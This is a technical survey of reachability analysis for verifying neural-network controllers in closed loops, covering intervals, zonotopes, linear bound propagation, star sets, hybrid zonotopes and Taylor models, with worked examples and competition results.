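# Verifying learned controllers with thousands of inputs and states: set propagation through large neural networks and ways to reduce dimension

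## Reachable sets and what a safety proof covers

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At each step, a fraction of a second apart, it takes numbers that describe the situation and computes a command. Engineers train such networks by trial and error in simulation or by having them imitate an existing controller, but a network that behaves well in training may still fail from a starting point that training missed. Formal verification aims to rule out such failures with a mathematical proof. Reachability analysis, one of the main ways to build that proof, begins with the set of all starting points the designers allow, computes the set of states the system could be in after each step, and checks that none of these sets contains a dangerous state. This often works for systems with a dozen variables, but it gets much harder when the network has thousands of inputs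 or the physical system takes thousands of variables to describe.

### The closed loop

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly friendly competition in which software tools try to verify twelve benchmark systems. One is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, which has to climb to a set altitude and stay there.

The aircraft is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Its state consists of twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Differential equations describe how the state changes. The controller is a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the state and sets three control signals, which stay fixed until the next reading. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the control signals change the state, which then determines the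 next signals.

The controller inputs are the numbers that the network reads. On the quadrotor they are the state, but in other systems they can differ from it. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the state consists of six numbers, the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars, while the network reads five, including the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. A controller that steers by camera may read thousands of pixels even though a handful of numbers describe the vehicle.

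Much of the research on verifying networks leaves out the plant, so it can miss unsafe behaviour. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, study an early version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 neural networks replace a very large lookup table. A typical check on these networks in isolation is that they command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Passing that check does not rule out a collision, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran analysed the whole control loop and found encounters that end in collision, even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

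### The question a proof has to answer

Write xₖ for the state after k control steps, π for the controller, and f for the plant's motion over one step, so that xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)). Let X₀ be the set of allowed starts, T the number of steps to examine, and Aₖ the set of states that count as unsafe at step k. The verification question is whether

for every x₀ in X₀ and every k from 0 to T, the state xₖ lies outside Aₖ.

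For the quadrotor, X₀ contains every position and velocity within 0.4 of zero in each coordinate, with the aircraft level and not rotating. T is 50 steps, or five seconds. The goal is an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06. The same formula can express this goal because the unsafe set may differ from step to step, so an altitude outside that range counts as unsafe only once the aircraft should have reached it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also includes a bounded disturbance at each step, and a proof must then hold for every disturbance as well as every start. With or without disturbances, the formula does not constrain step T + 1.

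A simulation follows the system from a single starting state. The quadrotor's start set has six free coordinates, so a grid of ten values per coordinate takes a million runs and still leaves the states between grid points untested. Simulations therefore cannot prove safety or, as Sasaki and colleagues put it, "simulations are not sound". A single run can disprove safety, however, if it enters the unsafe set, as happened with the competition's airplane benchmark. JuliaReach, one of the competing tools, started a run from the highest value of every coordinate, and the run reached a violation within seven control periods.

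Reachability analysis replaces the infinitely many runs with one sequence of sets. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines the sequence recursively. The first set, R₀, is X₀, and Rₖ₊₁ is the set of all f(x, π(x)) with x in Rₖ. Each Rₖ contains exactly the states the system can reach at step k, so the system is safe exactly when no Rₖ overlaps Aₖ.

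Computing these sets exactly is usually infeasible. The most common kind of neuron, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs, so it behaves as one of two linear functions depending on the sign of z. Ladner and Althoff (2023) point out in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that computing the exact output set of a network with n such neurons can require solving up to 2ⁿ linear subproblems, or about 10⁶⁰ for 200 neurons.

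Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set Sₖ that contains Rₖ and may be larger. If Sₖ does not intersect the unsafe set Aₖ at any step, neither does Rₖ, and the system is safe. If Sₖ does intersect Aₖ at some step, the result is "unknown", because the overlap may contain states the system can reach or only states added by the approximation, and Sₖ alone is not enough to tell which.

On the quadrotor benchmark, the tool CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and had to split the start set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although its simulations looked correct. It could prove the property only for starts within 0.004 of zero, a box one hundredth as wide as the full start set in each of the six coordinates. Since CORA proved the full case, JuliaReach's "unknown" was due to its loose reachable sets, not a fault in the controller.

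### What a sound verdict covers

A method is sound if its "safe" verdict holds for every case included in the verification problem. These cases belong to a mathematical model, and small changes to the model can reverse the verdict. Some methods for controllers that take images as input provide only a guarantee with a stated probability.

In the competition's single-pendulum problem, for example, the controller has to bring the pendulum's angle into a given range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, with each command held fixed until the network next reads the state. A fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the differential equations with a step-by-step approximation, in which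 the next state is the current state plus its rate of change times the length of the step, and they also list the specification as false. These verdicts are consistent because they concern three different systems. On the quadrotor, none of the four tools that could handle the problem, including CORA, reached a verdict using the same step-by-step approximation. An engineer relying on a proof has to ask which of these models the real hardware resembles.

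A safety proof may also assume that rounding errors are harmless. Computers round numbers, and a bound that is wrong in its last digit could in principle exclude a state that the system reaches. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a verification tool that guards against this by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. A proof from the faster mode is sound for exact real-number arithmetic only if rounding errors did not affect its conclusion.

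### Intervals and zonotopes

Set propagation carries an over-approximation through a network layer by layer. The simplest representation gives each number its own interval, so a set of states becomes a box. Adding two intervals adds their lower ends and their upper ends, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Negating an interval negates both ends and swaps them, so −[a, b] = [−b, −a]. An increasing function such as ReLU applies to each end separately. Propagating a box takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

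A box gives a range for each variable but not the relations between variables, so the bounds computed from it can be too wide. If x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms in x − x as independent and computes [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], when the answer is always 0. Related values are common in a network because every neuron in a layer takes the same inputs.

A zonotope keeps many of them. It is the set of all points

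c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₘgₘ, with every weight ε between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₘ are the generators. Each coordinate is then an expression in shared weights. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives two small cases: (1 + ε₁, 2 + ε₂) is an ordinary box, while (2 + ε₁, 2 + ε₁) is a line segment on which the two coordinates are always equal. With x written as ε₁, the difference x − x is ε₁ − ε₁ = 0, as it should be. To read off the bounds of one coordinate, take its centre plus and minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. Star sets, polynomial zonotopes and other richer representations extend the same idea.

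An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. It maps the zonotope c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ exactly to (Wc + b) + ε₁(Wg₁) + … + εₘ(Wgₘ), which is a zonotope with the same weights εᵢ and the same number of generators.

ReLU neurons are where error enters. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds of the neuron's weighted sum z. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero, so in both cases the result is exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph now has a kink inside the range, which no zonotope can follow. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph in a band between two parallel lines:

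λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ λz + u(1 − λ), where λ = u / (u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line runs parallel to it through the kink. Half the vertical thickness of the band is μ = −ul / (2(u − l)), and the zonotope represents the neuron's output as

λz + μ + μ·ε_new,

the middle line of the band plus one new generator that covers the thickness on either side. Other slopes also give valid bands, and Singh and colleagues chose this one because it minimises the band's area. The term λz carries the old generators along, so the output stays tied to the input. The price is that every unstable neuron adds a generator.

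### A worked example

A small network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. For x below 0, h₂ is 0 and y = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. For x ≥ 0, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The exact range of y is therefore [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges [0, 2] for h₁ and [0, 1] for h₂. To bound h₁ − h₂, it then pairs the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. No input produces either pair. For example, h₁ = 0 requires x = −1, but h₂ = 1 requires x = 1.

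For the zonotope, write x = ε₁.

- The first neuron receives 1 + ε₁, with bounds 0 and 2. It is stable, so h₁ = 1 + ε₁.
- The second receives ε₁, with bounds −1 and 1. It is unstable, with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, so h₂ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂.
- Subtracting gives y = 0.75 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂, which ranges over 0.75 ± 0.75, or [0, 1.5].

The result is half as wide as the interval result, though still wider than the true range. For h₂ alone, the zonotope's bounds of [−0.5, 1] are looser than the interval's because they include negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs. The zonotope is tighter for y because h₁ and h₂ share ε₁, and half of that term cancels.

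Suppose the safety requirement is y ≥ −0.5. The zonotope proves it, but the intervals do not. If the requirement is y ≤ 1.2, neither method proves it, even though it holds.

Cutting the input range at 0 fixes this. On each half both neurons are stable, the zonotope needs no band, and the two results together give exactly [0, 1]. Intervals improve less. On the upper half they still give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], because cutting removes the kink but does not restore the relation between h₁ and h₂. CROWN-Reach's 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor apply the same method on a larger scale, but the number of pieces doubles with each coordinate halved. Halving every coordinate of a twelve-dimensional start set makes 4,096 pieces, and halving a thousand coordinates makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

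### Four kinds of size

A "large" verification problem can be large in four different ways, and a method that copes with one of them may fail on another.

| Size | Quadrotor | A larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Controller inputs: numbers the network reads | 12 | 784 pixels, Singh and colleagues |
| Neurons in the hidden layers | 192 | 88,500, Singh and colleagues |
| Plant states: numbers that describe the plant | 12 | 270, Everett and colleagues |
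| Time steps: turns of the loop up to the horizon | 50 | 500, Sasaki and colleagues |

Each controller input that can vary independently adds a generator to the set, as does each unstable neuron. Each plant state adds an entry to every vector that describes the plant. Each time step passes the set through the whole loop again, including the over-approximation error from all earlier steps.

The larger cases in the table are separate systems, one with many neurons, another with many states and a third with many control steps. The network with 88,500 neurons classifies images of handwritten digits in a single pass, with no plant, and was trained in a way meant to make verification easier. The basic method behind the 270-state result assumes a linear plant. The 500-step case is a pole balanced on a cart, with only four states and a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA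 verified that benchmark only with the start set shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each coordinate, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on it because the control steps are so frequent. The competition's controllers have at most twelve inputs and a thousand neurons.

The four counts also don't capture everything that makes a problem hard. The spacecraft-docking benchmark in the 2026 competition has four states, 40 steps and a network with two hidden layers, yet no tool there proved it for the full start set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the benchmark's safety rule, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target by a nonlinear formula.

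## Estimating the cost before starting

An engineer can rule out some analyses with the four sizes and a calculator. The sizes can't show that an analysis will succeed, because sets may stay narrow in one controller and become too wide to be useful in another of the same size. To see how the sets behave, the engineer has to run the analysis for a few steps and take measurements.

### How many linear pieces a network can have

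If every ReLU in a network is fixed as either on or off (outputting zero), the network becomes a single affine function. Linear inequalities then describe the inputs that produce this on/off pattern, and a linear program, a fast and standard kind of optimisation, can check whether any of them leads to an unsafe output. An exact analysis treats each pattern as a separate subproblem, and a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ of them.

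No known method avoids this growth in every case. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove that deciding whether a network can produce an output of a given kind from a given set of inputs is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast way of always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which decades of work have produced no fast algorithm. Their proof corrects flaws in an earlier one and shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Confirming an unsafe output is easy once the right on/off pattern is known, but finding that pattern is hard. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and very simple specifications.

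The figure 2ⁿ is an upper bound, and many networks have far fewer patterns. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Three ReLUs allow eight patterns, but exactly one of x₂ and −x₂ is positive unless x₂ = 0, so only four patterns cover regions of the plane. On each of those regions, the output is either x₁ or x₂.

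Having few inputs also keeps the number of pieces down. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that for d inputs and h hidden layers of w neurons each, the number of pieces grows at most like w^(hd). Three layers of 64 neurons with two inputs give 64⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. With the quadrotor's twelve inputs, the formula gives 2²¹⁶, which doesn't help because the 192 neurons have only 2¹⁹² possible on/off patterns.

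Froese and colleagues also conclude that no exact method can do much better than going through the pieces one by one. This assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow notes that statements derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. He adds that the new algorithm gives no new results for problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same may well apply to network verification. The NP-hardness of verification doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds.

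Only unstable neurons can switch within a given input set, so k unstable neurons allow at most 2ᵏ patterns. If 20 of the quadrotor's 192 neurons are unstable, there are at most about a million patterns, few enough for a computer to go through. The number of unstable neurons depends heavily on how wide the input set is. Ladner and Althoff tested a digit classifier with six layers of 200 ReLUs. When every pixel could vary by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 44 per cent of the neurons had outputs stuck at or very near zero. At 0.001, about 71 per cent did.

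### Proofs without a time limit

Everything so far concerns a single pass through the network. Running the loop for a fixed number of steps multiplies the work, but removing the limit on steps changes the problem in kind. Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that it becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system, however long it runs. Their theorem holds even under these restrictions:

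- The controller is a ReLU network with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The width of the layers has no fixed limit.
- The plant simply copies the control signal into the next state.
- There is only one starting state.
- The question is whether one chosen output ever equals a fixed whole number, after any number of steps.

The six layers can be reduced to one if the numbers of inputs and outputs may grow.

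The proof constructs a controller that runs a computer program. The program uses two counters, each holding a whole number. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero, which is enough for any computation. The state of the plant holds the current line number and the two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. ReLUs can compute which line the program is on. If y = ReLU(p − m + 1), then ReLU(y − 2·ReLU(y − 1)) equals 1 when the line number p is m and 0 when p is any other whole number. The system reaches the program's last line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program of this kind halts.

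Schilling and Zimmermann also identify a class of plants for which the problem is semi-decidable. It includes plants that switch between several linear rules, a form that can express adaptive cruise control. For plants in this class, an algorithm can check the whole start set at once, one step at a time from step 0. If the system can reach the unsafe set, the algorithm eventually detects this and stops. If the system is safe, the algorithm runs forever, so a long run without an answer doesn't show whether the system is safe at later steps.

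This is one reason verification problems come with a horizon T. Individual controllers may still have proofs that cover all time. One approach is to find a safe set and show that one step from anywhere in it ends inside it, so the system cannot leave. With zonotopes, this means checking that one zonotope lies inside another, which Froese and colleagues note is itself intractable in the worst case.

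### Memory

Over-approximation avoids the 2ⁿ patterns but has to store the generators. A tool that stores a zonotope densely keeps one number for every pair of neuron and generator, at 8 bytes per number in double precision.

The largest network that Ladner and Althoff tested reads colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and has layers of up to 32,768 neurons. If every input can vary independently, the set starts with 3,072 generators. In the widest layer they need

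32,768 × 3,072 × 8 bytes ≈ 0.8 GB.

If every neuron in that layer is unstable, the layer adds 32,768 generators, for a total of 35,840:

32,768 × 35,840 × 8 bytes ≈ 9.4 GB.

A second layer of the same kind would bring the total to 18 GB. A new generator has only one non-zero entry at first, so a tool can store it compactly until the next affine layer spreads it over many neurons. Running time grows too, because an affine layer multiplies each generator by its weights. Passing a zonotope with 35,840 generators through the layer takes about as much computation as running the layer on 35,841 separate inputs.

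By contrast, the quadrotor needs little memory, even if all 192 neurons are unstable at each of the 50 steps and the tool never discards a generator. In that case the network adds 9,600 generators to the original 12, and storing them all for a layer of 64 neurons takes about 5 MB. Memory is a problem for wide networks with many inputs, but much less of one for small controllers that run for a long time.

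### Splitting

Splitting the start set can take a lot of computation even for a small plant, so the first step is to count the coordinates that actually vary. Splitting each of 12 states into four parts gives 4¹² boxes, or about 16.8 million. CROWN-Reach took about 3.4 seconds per box on the quadrotor benchmark, and at that rate all of the boxes would take 1.8 years. But only six coordinates vary in the quadrotor's start set, and splitting each of those into four gives 4,096 boxes, which would take just under four hours.

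For the colour images above, halving each of the 3,072 inputs once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

The number of boxes a problem needs also depends on how much each box can describe. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues trained controllers that divide the state space into boxes and follow one simple rule in each. On a 12-state quadrotor, they needed 412 boxes to reach the target performance when each rule was a constant command, but only one when the command could vary linearly with the state. Using a more expressive rule in each box may therefore help more than dividing the state space more finely.

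### The wrapping effect

An analysis that has enough memory and doesn't need to split can still fail because its sets become too wide. The usual cause is the wrapping effect, in which each stage encloses a set that is already too large and adds its own error.

Boxes show most clearly how overestimation grows from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), and the next turns (p, q) into ((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2). Together the two layers return the original x and y. But if x and y lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for p and q, and the same interval for both outputs. The resulting box is twice as wide as the true range, and ten such pairs of layers would make it 1,024 times as wide.

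For zonotopes, the error starts with the bands around unstable neurons, and later layers may stretch these bands. Wider sets also produce thicker bands. For example, doubling a neuron's bounds from ±1 to ±2 doubles the half-thickness from 0.25 to 0.5. Some stable neurons also become unstable. A neuron with a true range of [0.1, 0.9] needs no band, but it gets one if the computed range is [−0.3, 1.3].

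The same thing happens from one time step to the next. Take a plant with one state, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, and a controller that outputs uₖ = −0.5xₖ. The state halves at every step, so the system is as well behaved as one could wish. Now suppose the analysis adds an error of 0.01 per step. If it keeps track of how u depends on x, the half-width r of the computed set follows

rₖ₊₁ = 0.5rₖ + 0.01.

If it passes u to the plant as a separate interval, the relation is lost and the two ranges add up:

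rₖ₊₁ = rₖ + 0.5rₖ + 0.01 = 1.5rₖ + 0.01.

| Step | True half-width | Relation kept | Relation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 2.275 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 7.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 58.8 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 3,392 |

In general, the width follows rₖ₊₁ = a·rₖ + e. If a is below 1, the width settles at e/(1 − a). If a is above 1, it grows exponentially, and tighter bounds on the network only delay the failure. With a = 1.5, shrinking both the start set and the error e tenfold adds fewer than six steps. Lowering a to 1.05 would help far more, because the same tenfold reduction would then add 47 steps.

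*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that early tools for closed loops produced very large errors when they combined interval bounds on the network with a separate analysis of the plant, mainly because this approach ignored the interaction between network and plant.

### What limited POLAR-Express in 2023

POLAR-Express is a verification tool that represents sets with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an error interval (see "Choosing how to represent sets inside a large network"). Wang and colleagues compared it with six other approaches on benchmarks with up to 12 states. They concluded that scalability depended mainly on the number of states, the length of a control step and the total number of steps.

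The number of states matters because the polynomials use the state variables. A full polynomial of degree three has 10 terms in two variables, 455 in twelve and about 3.4 million in 270. On a single thread, POLAR-Express took under 8 seconds on every two-state benchmark and about 17 minutes on a 12-state quadrotor, or about 9 minutes with 12 threads.

Tracking how the current state depends on the starting state gets harder as control steps get longer and as their number grows. Shortening the steps has a drawback, because halving their length doubles the number needed to cover the same period. The cart-pole benchmark is a difficult case because it has 500 steps.

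These conclusions are the team's judgement from benchmarks that differ in many ways at once. Three controllers with six inputs took 4.5, 10.6 and 55 seconds on one thread, so dimension alone predicts running time poorly. The results also date from 2023, when NNV failed on the 12-state quadrotor after one step, a combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* failed after three, and JuliaReach's sets grew uncontrollably after 25. CORA's computed sets did not contain all the simulated runs, so its result was unsound. By 2026, CORA could prove the competition's quadrotor benchmark.

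### Reading a trial run

Published timings are a weak guide to how long a new controller will take to verify, even for the same plant. The 17-minute proof was for a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, a smooth alternative to ReLU. It is also a result for Polar, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, because Polar works identically to single-threaded POLAR-Express on networks without ReLUs. Tian and colleagues ran Polar on a 12-state quadrotor with a controller of the same size that used tanh neurons, which are also smooth, and Polar completed two steps in two hours. The type of neuron may not explain the difference, because the two teams trained their own networks and chose their own settings. Tian and colleagues also saw results change significantly between networks that differed only in their weights.

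A trial run of about five steps from the full start set is therefore a sensible first test. A few hundred simulations from random starts should accompany it. Their spread at each layer and each step can only underestimate the true width, so the ratio of computed to simulated width gives a rough measure of the over-approximation. The following measurements then help to locate the bottleneck:

- **Unstable neurons.** Repeat the first step with a start set one tenth as wide. If the count drops sharply, the width of the set is the problem, and splitting may work if few coordinates vary. If most neurons stay unstable, the network itself is the bottleneck ("Choosing how to represent sets inside a large network").
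- **Generator count.** Multiply it by the width of the largest layer and by 8 bytes. If the result exceeds the available memory, check where the generators come from. If most come from the inputs, the controller reads too many numbers ("Finding and removing inputs and states that matter little", "Compressing inputs with principal component analysis"). If most come from unstable neurons, the layers are too wide ("Merging neurons to shrink the controller").
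- **Set width per layer.** A ratio that climbs steeply within the first pass points to error building up through the network's depth, and a richer set representation is the thing to try.
- **Set width per step.** If the first pass is tight but the ratio then grows by a steady factor, the loop is the bottleneck ("Following the closed loop over many states and time steps"). The growth of the computed width also gives a forecast. A half-width of 0.01 that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step reaches 1 after about 25 steps, halfway through a 50-step horizon. If computed and simulated widths nearly agree and the set still touches the unsafe region, a tighter analysis is unlikely to help, and the controller needs checking.
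- **Time spent on the plant.** In POLAR-Express's single-threaded runs, the plant took about a fifth of the time on the quadrotor and over half on a spacecraft-docking problem. If this share dominates and rises with the number of states, the plant model is too large ("Replacing a large plant with a smaller model").

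## Choosing how to represent sets inside a large network

If a trial run shows sets widening from layer to layer, or generators filling the memory, the zonotope may be the wrong representation. It encloses an unstable ReLU in the same band whatever the safety property is, and every band adds a generator. The main alternatives are linear bound propagation, star sets, hybrid zonotopes, Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes. They differ mostly in how they handle a ReLU and in how much computation it takes to get a bound from the result.

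The small network from the first section is enough to compare the set representations. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂. The true range of y is [0, 1]. The zonotope gives [0, 1.5], so it cannot prove that y ≤ 1.2.

### Linear bound propagation

The CROWN family of methods doesn't compute a set of outputs. It looks for one linear function of the inputs that never exceeds a chosen output and another that never falls below it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the calculation as a backward pass, much like the one used in training. For a lower bound it goes as follows:

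1. Find bounds l and u on the weighted sum z of every hidden neuron.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. These weights form a row of coefficients.
3. Replace each unstable neuron by a line. Its output never exceeds λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l), and never falls below αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. A neuron with a positive coefficient needs the line below it, and one with a negative coefficient needs the line above it.
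4. Multiply the row by the layer's weight matrix, which gives a row of coefficients for the layer before, and collect the constants.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the row refers to the inputs. If the inputs form a box with centre m and half-widths r, the smallest value of a·x + b is a·m + b − Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ.

In the small network, h₁ is stable, so y = x + 1 − h₂. Replacing h₂ with the line above it, 0.5x + 0.5, gives the lower bound y ≥ 0.5x + 0.5 ≥ 0. Replacing h₂ with a line below it, αx, gives the upper bound y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x. The largest value of this upper bound is 2 when α = 0, 1.5 when α = 0.5 (the same as the zonotope's), and 1 when α = 1. Setting α = 1 therefore gives the exact range and proves y ≤ 1.2 without cutting the input in half.

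Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can search for good slopes and stop at any time without losing soundness. The method α-CROWN searches by gradient ascent, with a separate slope for each unstable neuron.

The backward pass uses little memory for a controller with many inputs and few outputs because it stores one row per bound. A controller with four commands needs eight rows, four for lower bounds and four for upper bounds. At 8 bytes per entry, these rows take up about 2 MB in a layer of 32,768 neurons, compared with 9.4 GB for the zonotope for the colour images in the previous section in a layer of the same width. The number of inputs affects only the final multiplication of the backward pass.

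Step 1 takes the most time and memory. Intervals give exact bounds for the first hidden layer if the inputs form a box, but they get loose in later layers. Tight bounds there require a separate backward pass from each neuron that might be unstable, with two rows per neuron. If all 32,768 neurons in a layer need a backward pass and the layer before is equally wide, the rows take up 17 GB. A tool can process the rows in batches, which saves memory but not time, or it can use intervals and accept looser results. Linear bounds are still the natural first choice for wide networks with thousands of inputs.

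### Star sets

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, but its weights can satisfy any linear inequalities Cα ≤ d, whereas a zonotope only requires each weight to lie between −1 and 1. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses star sets to verify an emergency braking system. An affine layer changes the centre and the vectors but not the inequalities. Cutting the set along a plane is just as easy, because keeping only the points with Hx ≤ g adds one inequality on the weights, (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, where the columns of V are the vectors. Cutting a zonotope this way usually produces a set that is not a zonotope.

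This allows an exact treatment of ReLU. At each unstable neuron, the tool cuts the star in two at z = 0 and sets the neuron's output to zero in the negative part. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ stars at the end. The cheaper version keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle, which adds one new weight h and three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ λ(z − l).

The triangle has half the area of the zonotope's band. It gives the exact range [0, 1] in the small network and doesn't require searching for a slope, because both of its lower sides apply at once.

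Bounds are harder to compute for a star set than for a zonotope. A zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values, whereas a star set needs two linear programs per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Each program has one variable per varying input and one per unstable neuron encountered so far, so a network with thousands of both requires thousands of programs with thousands of variables. Star sets suit small and medium ReLU networks, particularly when the engineer wants an exact answer or the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

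### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope adds on/off choices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, define it as the set of all points

c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b, subject to A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b,

where each entry of ξ_c lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of ξ_b is either −1 or 1. The columns of G_b are the binary generators. An affine layer multiplies c, G_c and G_b by its weights. The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, and one binary generator can select between them, so the representation stays exact.

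Storage grows steadily with the number of unstable neurons, since a single formula with k binary generators can describe up to 2ᵏ pieces. However, finding the range of n coordinates requires solving 2n mixed-integer linear programs (linear programs in which some variables must be integers), each of which can take exponential time.

Zhang and colleagues let the user give up some exactness through a parameter γ between 0 and 1. A neuron with range [l, u] gets the triangle instead of a binary generator if the smaller of |l| and |u| is at most γ times the larger. For a range of [−0.1, 2], the ratio is 0.05 and the triangle is thin, so it loses little exactness. At γ = 0 every neuron is represented exactly, and at γ = 1 no binary generators remain.

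One test of hybrid zonotopes used a ground robot with four states, linear motion and a controller of 100 neurons. Computing exact reachable sets for five steps took 47 seconds. Merging similar neurons first (see "Merging neurons to shrink the controller") left only 3 to 13 neurons at each step, but the run took 63 seconds, presumably because choosing the merges requires solving additional mixed-integer programs. Hybrid zonotopes are a reasonable choice for controllers of about this size when exactness matters, but there is little evidence for them on large networks.

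### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Both of these representations can follow curved sets. A Taylor model describes each neuron as p(x₀) + I, where p is a polynomial in the starting variables and the remainder I is an interval that covers the error. An affine layer acts exactly on the polynomial. The remainders form a box, and enclosing its image in a new box after every layer would bring back the wrapping effect. POLAR-Express, the tool by Wang and colleagues, therefore keeps the original box together with the product of all the matrices applied to it, and computes an interval only when needed. For the pair of layers in the previous section that doubled a box while returning x and y unchanged, the product of the matrices is the identity, so the remainder doesn't grow.

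At an activation, the tool approximates the function by a polynomial, substitutes p into it and adds the error to the remainder. For ReLU it uses Bernstein polynomials, which lie on or above any convex function. The largest gap is at z = 0, so shifting the polynomial down by half of that gap centres the error on zero. With degree one, this gives exactly the zonotope's band. For z between −1 and 1, the degree-two polynomial is (z + 1)²/4 before the shift, and it reduces the error from ±0.25 to ±0.125.

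For the small network, the degree-two model gives y = 0.875 + 0.5x − 0.25x² ± 0.125, with a range of [0, 1.25]. This range is tighter than the zonotope's but still too wide to prove y ≤ 1.2. Finding the range of a polynomial is also a separate step, and bounding this one term by term gives [0, 1.5], which is no better than the zonotope's range.

A closer fit to the activation doesn't always produce a tighter result. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of a sigmoid whose error intervals are about 0.0003 and 0.0005 wide. When they substitute the same input model into both, the closer fit has a remainder 0.094 wide and the other has one 0.051 wide. Their tool computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation and keeps whichever has the smaller remainder after substitution.

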